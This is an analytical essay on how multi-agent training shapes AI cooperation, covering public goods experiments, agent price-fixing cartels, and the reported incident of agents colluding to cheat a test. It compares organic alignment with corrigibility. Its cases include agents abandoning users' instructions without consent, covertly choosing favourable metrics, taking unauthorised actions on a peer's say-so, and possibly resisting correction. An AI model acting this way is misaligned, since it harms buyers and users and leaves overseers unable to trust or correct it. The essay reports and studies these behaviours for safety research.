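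At a risk of 10 per cent, however, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units even when told to care only about themselves. Contributing nothing would have left each player with an expected 36 units instead of 20. Extreme caution could explain giving at 10 per cent risk, but not at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk. In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked which choice would leave a player with more units on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, yet under the ordinary prompt they contributed almost the same amount at both.

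The models did respond to their partners. The researchers placed each model with five scripted players who always gave 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in giving, and risk explained at most 5 per cent. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always made the most profitable choice. Oddly, Qwen gave the most to partners who gave nothing.

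Contributions made after the outcome was settled are stronger evidence that a model was following a formula, because no belief about its partners could justify them. Qwen gave another 12 units per game after the target had become unreachable, and Grok gave another 16 after the pool was full. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped giving once the outcome was settled. Some of the waste may have come from poor arithmetic, since players had to add up the pool themselves.

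A strategy that works among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Gemini agents gave exactly 2 in almost every round, so groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target with nothing to spare. Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round, and when one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude agents tended to give slightly more than their share, so a group of them could make up for what a Qwen agent didn't give.

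The study also simulated which models would spread if users copied those that earned more. In a population of six agents, all in the same group, Qwen did best, because the agent that gives least in a group always keeps the most. With 30 agents mixed at random into groups of six, Gemini did best when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. In this larger population, an agent that makes its own groups fail falls behind agents in other groups. So for agents that care about their standing, it matters whether they compete with their own group or with a wider population.

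### Telling concern from habit

Agents that cooperate for different reasons should behave differently when the situation changes. For example, three agents might all contribute in a repeated public goods game with 4 players and a multiplier of 1.6. One gives every other member's payoff 0.7 times the weight of its own. Another is selfish and contributes only to keep its partners cooperating. The third has simply learned to contribute. The table shows what each should do when researchers change the game.

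| Change to the game | Concern for others | Selfish reciprocity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier falls to 0.8 | Keeps | Keeps | Contributes |
| Single round, choice stays secret | Contributes | Keeps | Contributes |
| Same payoffs, new story and labels | No change | No change | May change |
| 1,000 anonymous members | Contributes | Keeps | Contributes |

Changing the payoffs is the best way to tell whether an agent cooperates out of concern for the group or out of habit. With a multiplier of 0.8, each contributed unit shrinks the group's total by 0.2, so an agent that cares about the group should stop contributing. Likewise, it should give nothing in the collective-risk game when the risk is zero, since giving then only lowers the group's total. Researchers can also vary how much an agent must give up to help others. An agent that weights others' gains at 0.7 of its own should give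 up 1 unit if others gain more than about 1.43 units in total, and refuse if they gain less. If it switched at a consistent point across many different games, that would be good evidence that it takes others' results into account.

Disguised games show whether an agent responds to the payoffs or to a familiar story. Piche and colleagues labelled the actions A and B for this reason. Another useful test keeps the story but reverses the payoffs, so that the action called "cooperate" harms the group. Small hints can have a large effect. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that suggested an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same.

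To test whether an agent cares about others or is seeking reputation or repayment, researchers can check whether it gives something up to help them. The recipient must be unable to return the favour, and no future partner should learn of the choice. The experiments by Perrault and Wilder came close to this. An agent may still suspect that researchers are watching, but placing the choice within a long, ordinary task can reduce that suspicion. For example, researchers could check whether the agent releases shared computing time that it no longer needs.

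Testing agents in larger groups can show whether their concern grows with the number of people affected, as it does in an agent that adds up others' payoffs but not in one that averages them. An agent that contributes out of habit would also keep contributing in a larger group, so researchers should run the large-group game with a multiplier of 1.6, where contributions raise the group's total payoff, and with one of 0.8, where they lower it. Researchers should also vary how many past rounds agents can see, since a longer record made many post-trained models less cooperative.

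An agent could still learn a more complicated formula that passes all of these tests, especially if its developer trains it on them. Some of the games therefore have to stay secret until training is over, as in the Concordia contest.

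## Which group does the trained agent end up serving?

Games like these show how an agent treats the other players, but not always how its actions affect people outside the game. Agents that cooperate well with each other sometimes do those people more harm than agents that compete.

### A cartel with a rising team reward

Suppose three sellers compete on price for 1,000 buyers. If all three agree to charge more, each seller gains 5, or 15 in total, while each buyer loses 0.02, or 20 in total. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain because the higher price prevents some purchases, and nobody gets the value of those.

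Fixing prices raises the reward by 15 if a developer trains the sellers' agents on a team reward, but lowers it by 5 if the reward is the total payoff of all 1,003 participants. Agents trained with the same algorithm will therefore learn to form a cartel or to avoid one, depending on whose payoffs the developer includes in the reward.

Some concern for buyers may not be enough. Suppose each agent adds everyone else's payoffs to its own with a weight of w, and the cartel needs all three sellers. Joining changes an agent's reward by

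5 + w × (10 − 20) = 5 − 10w,

where 10 is the gain to the other two sellers. The agent joins unless w is above 0.5.

The buyers' losses are also harder to detect, because a buyer's payoff changes for many reasons, whereas a seller knows its own profit exactly. If each buyer's payoff varies independently with a variance of 1, the estimate used earlier for team rewards implies that detecting the overall loss of 5 takes about 320 rounds with the cartel and 320 without it. A developer who drops noisy measurements to speed up training would therefore leave out the buyers the cartel harms. Buyers can also be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them, since a market simulation may represent them only as a formula for how much sells at each price.

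A team reward also removes the incentive to undercut, which usually breaks up a cartel. Suppose a seller that undercuts takes nearly all of the extra profit of 15 for one round, then the others match its price and the extra profit disappears for good. A self-interested seller compares 15 now with 5 in every round, which is worth 5 ÷ (1 − γ), so it stays in the cartel if its discount factor γ is above 2/3. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 7/8 for eight sellers. With a team reward, undercutting never increases a seller's reward, because it only moves profit from one member to another and then eliminates it.

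### Collusion between self-interested sellers

Sellers' agents can collude without any team reward. In the pricing experiments of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

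The explicit agreements are stronger evidence than the matching prices. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, so a match is suspicious only if the price is well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how much more buyers paid. Still, the result fits reciprocity. A seller that can see its rivals' prices can answer a price cut with one of its own, and this threat keeps prices high, just as tit-for-tat sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Banning private messages would not remove the threat, because sellers could still see each other's prices.

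### Copies that fail together

Similar agents don't always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of one model with similar instructions and information tend to make the same choice, so if one makes a bad decision, the others probably will too.

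An average cooperation rate can hide this risk. Suppose 100 agents share a resource that survives as long as no more than 30 of them overharvest at once, and each overharvests in 10 per cent of rounds. The average cooperation rate is then 90 per cent, whether or not the agents decide independently. If they do, about 10 overharvest in a typical round and the number practically never exceeds 30. If they all make the same choice, all 100 overharvest in one round out of ten, and the resource is soon gone.

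Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all flooded the system with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anyone else who depended on such a system would have been shut out as well.

### Peace between agents, at a user's expense

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible tasks. It gave three copies of a model the same program to convert, each into a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. Each agent soon assumed the others were deliberately getting in its way, and they began to obstruct each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run, and recorded whether all three agents accepted a truce, one won by force, all but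 one gave up, or they reached no settlement.

Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos models, however, one agent first won by force and only later backed down and agreed to a truce, so the newer models' better results don't mean that capable agents are naturally restrained.

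Agents can also reach a truce without serving their users. In many successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which is probably what their users would have wanted. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the versions of the program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, though no user had agreed to this. The agent that was assigned the Rust language looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and the written reasoning in one run included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

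The 98 per cent figure therefore measures how well the agents cooperated with each other. To find out whether the agents served the people they represented, researchers would also need to count how often the agents stopped to consult those people.

### Why would an agent give up its own score?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately began collaborating, and attributes this to generalisation from multi-agent training. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, describes some agents that risked failing their own test so that the group could learn something useful. Several of them ended their attempts early as a result. Cotra also found that agents didn't free-ride and were often eager to help their peers. Since the group's aim was to cheat on the test, helping each other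 worked against the people running it.

Training on individual scores should discourage such sacrifices. One possible explanation for them is that the agents had learned from a shared reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, and each is rewarded for the total number of tasks the group solves. Working alone, they can expect to solve 1 task between them. If one agent abandons its task to try a risky approach, and its findings double the others' chances to 40 per cent, the expected total rises to 1.6, so training reinforces the sacrifice.

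On easy tasks, where each agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the expected total is 4.5, but with a sacrifice it is at most 4. A team reward therefore favours sacrifice mainly when tasks are hard. If the agents are later scored separately on a test, they gain nothing from sacrifice, but they may keep doing what worked in training.

Biologists explain self-sacrifice between relatives in a similar way, through kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

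r × b > c,

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relatives gain and r measures how likely they are to share the gene. If an animal dies saving four siblings, each with a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene, one copy is lost and two are saved on average. Copies of a language model are even closer than siblings, since they share the whole network.

But the analogy is incomplete, because a gene for helping survives in the siblings it saves, whereas reinforcement learning makes whatever actions led to reward more likely. If each copy is scored separately, training teaches the copies to use the help they receive and to avoid giving up their own score to help others. For shared networks to produce helping, the agent that made the sacrifice must also be rewarded for the group's success, as it is with a team reward.

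OpenAI has used shared rewards before, including through the "team spirit" weight in Dota 2, but that is weak evidence of how it trained a language model years later. OpenAI attributes the collaboration in general to multi-agent training, which doesn't establish whether a shared reward produced the sacrifices.

### Obedience instead of altruism

A rival explanation doesn't assume that the agent cares about the group. If training rewards sub-agents for their coordinator's final result, a sub-agent can do well by following the instructions it finds, without understanding how they serve the larger task. It may then follow instructions from any agent, even when that means losing its own score. Moonshot's sub-agents couldn't learn this habit because they were frozen during training.

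Ants cooperate in much the same way. They follow chemical signals left by other ants without needing to know what the colony requires, and some parasites exploit this by imitating the signals.

The evidence so far fits both explanations. Cotra reports that some agents volunteered, which suggests concern for the group, but also that agents often pressured each other into sacrifices. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action as unauthorised but went ahead after another agent gave it permission, which looks more like obedience. Other agents refused to take part, so neither tendency controlled all of them.

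Self-interest may also explain some cases. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent considered its own score nearly lost. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of passing gives up very little by helping others, and it may benefit if the group finds something that helps it too. In the discussion of *Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, one reader doubts that self-interest is enough, because the agents had no way to hold each other to promises and no reason to expect another round. The reader also points out that if agents identify with the whole group, altruism and self-interest become harder to tell apart.

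Researchers could separate these explanations by varying who asks for a sacrifice and who would benefit from it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent with a good chance of passing its own test.

| Situation | Learned group reward | Obedience | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, but others would gain more than the agent loses | Gives up its score | Keeps its score | Keeps its score |
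| Another agent asks, but nobody would gain | Keeps its score | Gives up its score | Keeps its score |
| Another agent asks, and others would gain less than the agent loses | Keeps its score | Gives up its score | Keeps its score |

To find what in training causes the behavior, researchers could train three copies of one model, rewarding one for its own score, one for the group's total without instructions from other agents, and one for following a coordinator's instructions. They would then give all three copies the same tests, with separate scores. If only the copy trained on the group's total made sacrifices without being asked, that would be good evidence that the group reward caused them.

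Perrault and Wilder found that GPT 5.6 Sol favoured copies of itself and models with similar goals. Training in teams of copies might produce that preference, but the experiments didn't cover the model's training.

### Distrust is only a partial remedy

The right remedy depends on the cause. OpenAI is building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help if the agents were too obedient, but it would do much less if they had learned to value their peers' success, because they might then help their peers without being told to.

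Agents also can't simply trust each other less. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options, such as routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports where they overlapped. As that scout lied more often, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

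Another experiment rewarded trust instead of suspicion. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options in decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. More suspicion would have helped with the lying scout, but it could have made these groups even worse at listening to a member with new evidence.

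Training could teach an agent to treat facts and instructions from its peers differently. The agent can take a peer's evidence seriously without accepting that the peer has authority to assign it a new goal.

### The case for organic alignment

Softmax wants to do more multi-agent training, despite the risk that it could produce loyalty to the wrong group. The AI company is run by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch and former interim chief executive of OpenAI. Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* describes his aim as building AI systems that genuinely care for their local communities instead of following rigid rules.

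Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes organic alignment, in which individuals that depend on each other come to share a deeper goal, the flourishing of their whole group, even though their everyday goals differ. It compares this to the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but both support the organism. Softmax plans to train agents in simple simulated worlds until small groups align. Each successful group would then act as a larger agent in the next stage, and the process would repeat until the agents could align with people.

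The best argument for this approach is that any chain of command depends on the rules or the person at the top being right, and a more capable system may carry out a mistaken order more effectively. In the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a commenter giving Softmax's view argues that any fixed description of good behaviour will fail in a new enough situation, and that people's orders will eventually be wrong too. On this view, only an agent that sees itself as part of human civilisation and wants it to flourish can be safe.

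A second argument is that language models may need to practice social reasoning in worlds where agents bargain, build reputations and repair trust, just as practice improved their programming. Agarwal (2026) points out in *Red Button, Blue Button*, written for Softmax, that models read a great deal of code but became much better programmers once they could train on tasks with testable answers. In Anthropic's experiment with private facts, most of the models did far worse in groups than they could have done alone, which supports this.

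In Agarwal's example poll, everyone presses a red or a blue button. Those who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if more than half of people press blue. Red is the safe choice for someone considering only their own survival. But if 1,000 people plan to press red, anyone who presses blue by mistake dies, whereas if they plan to press blue, up to 499 can press red by mistake and everyone still survives. Agarwal observed that models chose red more often when asked to reason explicitly, though small changes in wording also changed their answers. Practice with other agents might teach a model to consider which plan a real population could carry out.

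### What if the group no longer needs people?

The weak point of organic alignment is the step from depending on others to caring about them. Suppose an AI agent gives up 1 point a round to support people, and in return gets 3 points from their work that it would otherwise lose, so supporting them is in its interest. If better AI systems later reduce the value of people's work to 0.5 points, interdependence no longer gives the agent a reason to help. It will continue only if it has come to care about people for their own sake, which is what the training was supposed to achieve.

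The cells in a body have a common interest because they are nearly identical genetically, and most can pass on their genes only if the whole organism reproduces. People and AI agents have no such common interest, so we can't infer from bodies which group a trained agent will end up serving. Even within a body, some cells turn cancerous and multiply at the expense of the rest.

Groups that cooperate well can treat outsiders terribly. Agarwal acknowledges this, listing slavery and factory farming among the failures of human societies, and warns that agents in a multi-agent world might learn to hide their motives. Critics in the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later* add that a group can produce a leader like Stalin, and that AI agents aligned with each other might come to see people as parasites instead of useful members.

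Softmax's benchmark measures how well AI agents align with each other, and Softmax plans to add human participants later. This weakens one reply Softmax could make, that people must belong to the group from the start. Until people are added, a high score will show that an agent is a good teammate for other AI agents, but a reliable member of a cartel is a good teammate too.

### The case for answering to people

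Others want AI agents to remain corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for them. A critic in the same discussion wants corrigible AI systems that follow a specification precisely, and doubts that training in simulated social worlds could produce them. Such an agent could still cooperate with other agents, but human decisions would take priority over its group's aims.

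The main advantage is that people can fix mistakes. A designer may count the wrong group, choose a poor welfare function or train agents in an unrepresentative world. People can stop agents that accept correction and change their reward, but agents loyal mainly to each other may treat correction as a threat to the group. OpenAI takes this side, saying that companies must keep AI systems under meaningful human control. It is training its models to stay within their original task and permissions even when other agents are persuasive.

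Softmax's objection about bad orders still applies to the cartel. The sellers' agents may be perfectly obedient, but owners who profit from high prices have no reason to stop them. Human oversight protects the buyers only if somebody other than the owners, such as a competition authority, can see what is happening and intervene. Anthropic adds that existing institutions rely on people being able to keep up with what they supervise, and agents may interact too quickly for that.

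The critic answers that an agent can have values it endorses on reflection and still follow a specification and accept correction. This position seems stronger because an agent that cares about the wrong group may be impossible to fix if it also resists correction. An agent that accepts correction can still learn to refuse clearly harmful orders, as long as it doesn't resist when people stop or retrain it.

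That doesn't rule out Softmax's kind of training. Developers could use multi-agent worlds to teach negotiation, trust and concern for others, and include people who can stop the group at any time. In the hardest test, the person in charge would have nothing to offer the agents and no way to punish them. That person would tell the group to abandon a joint project that is earning it a high reward, while some agents urge the others to carry on. Researchers could then count how many agents stop.
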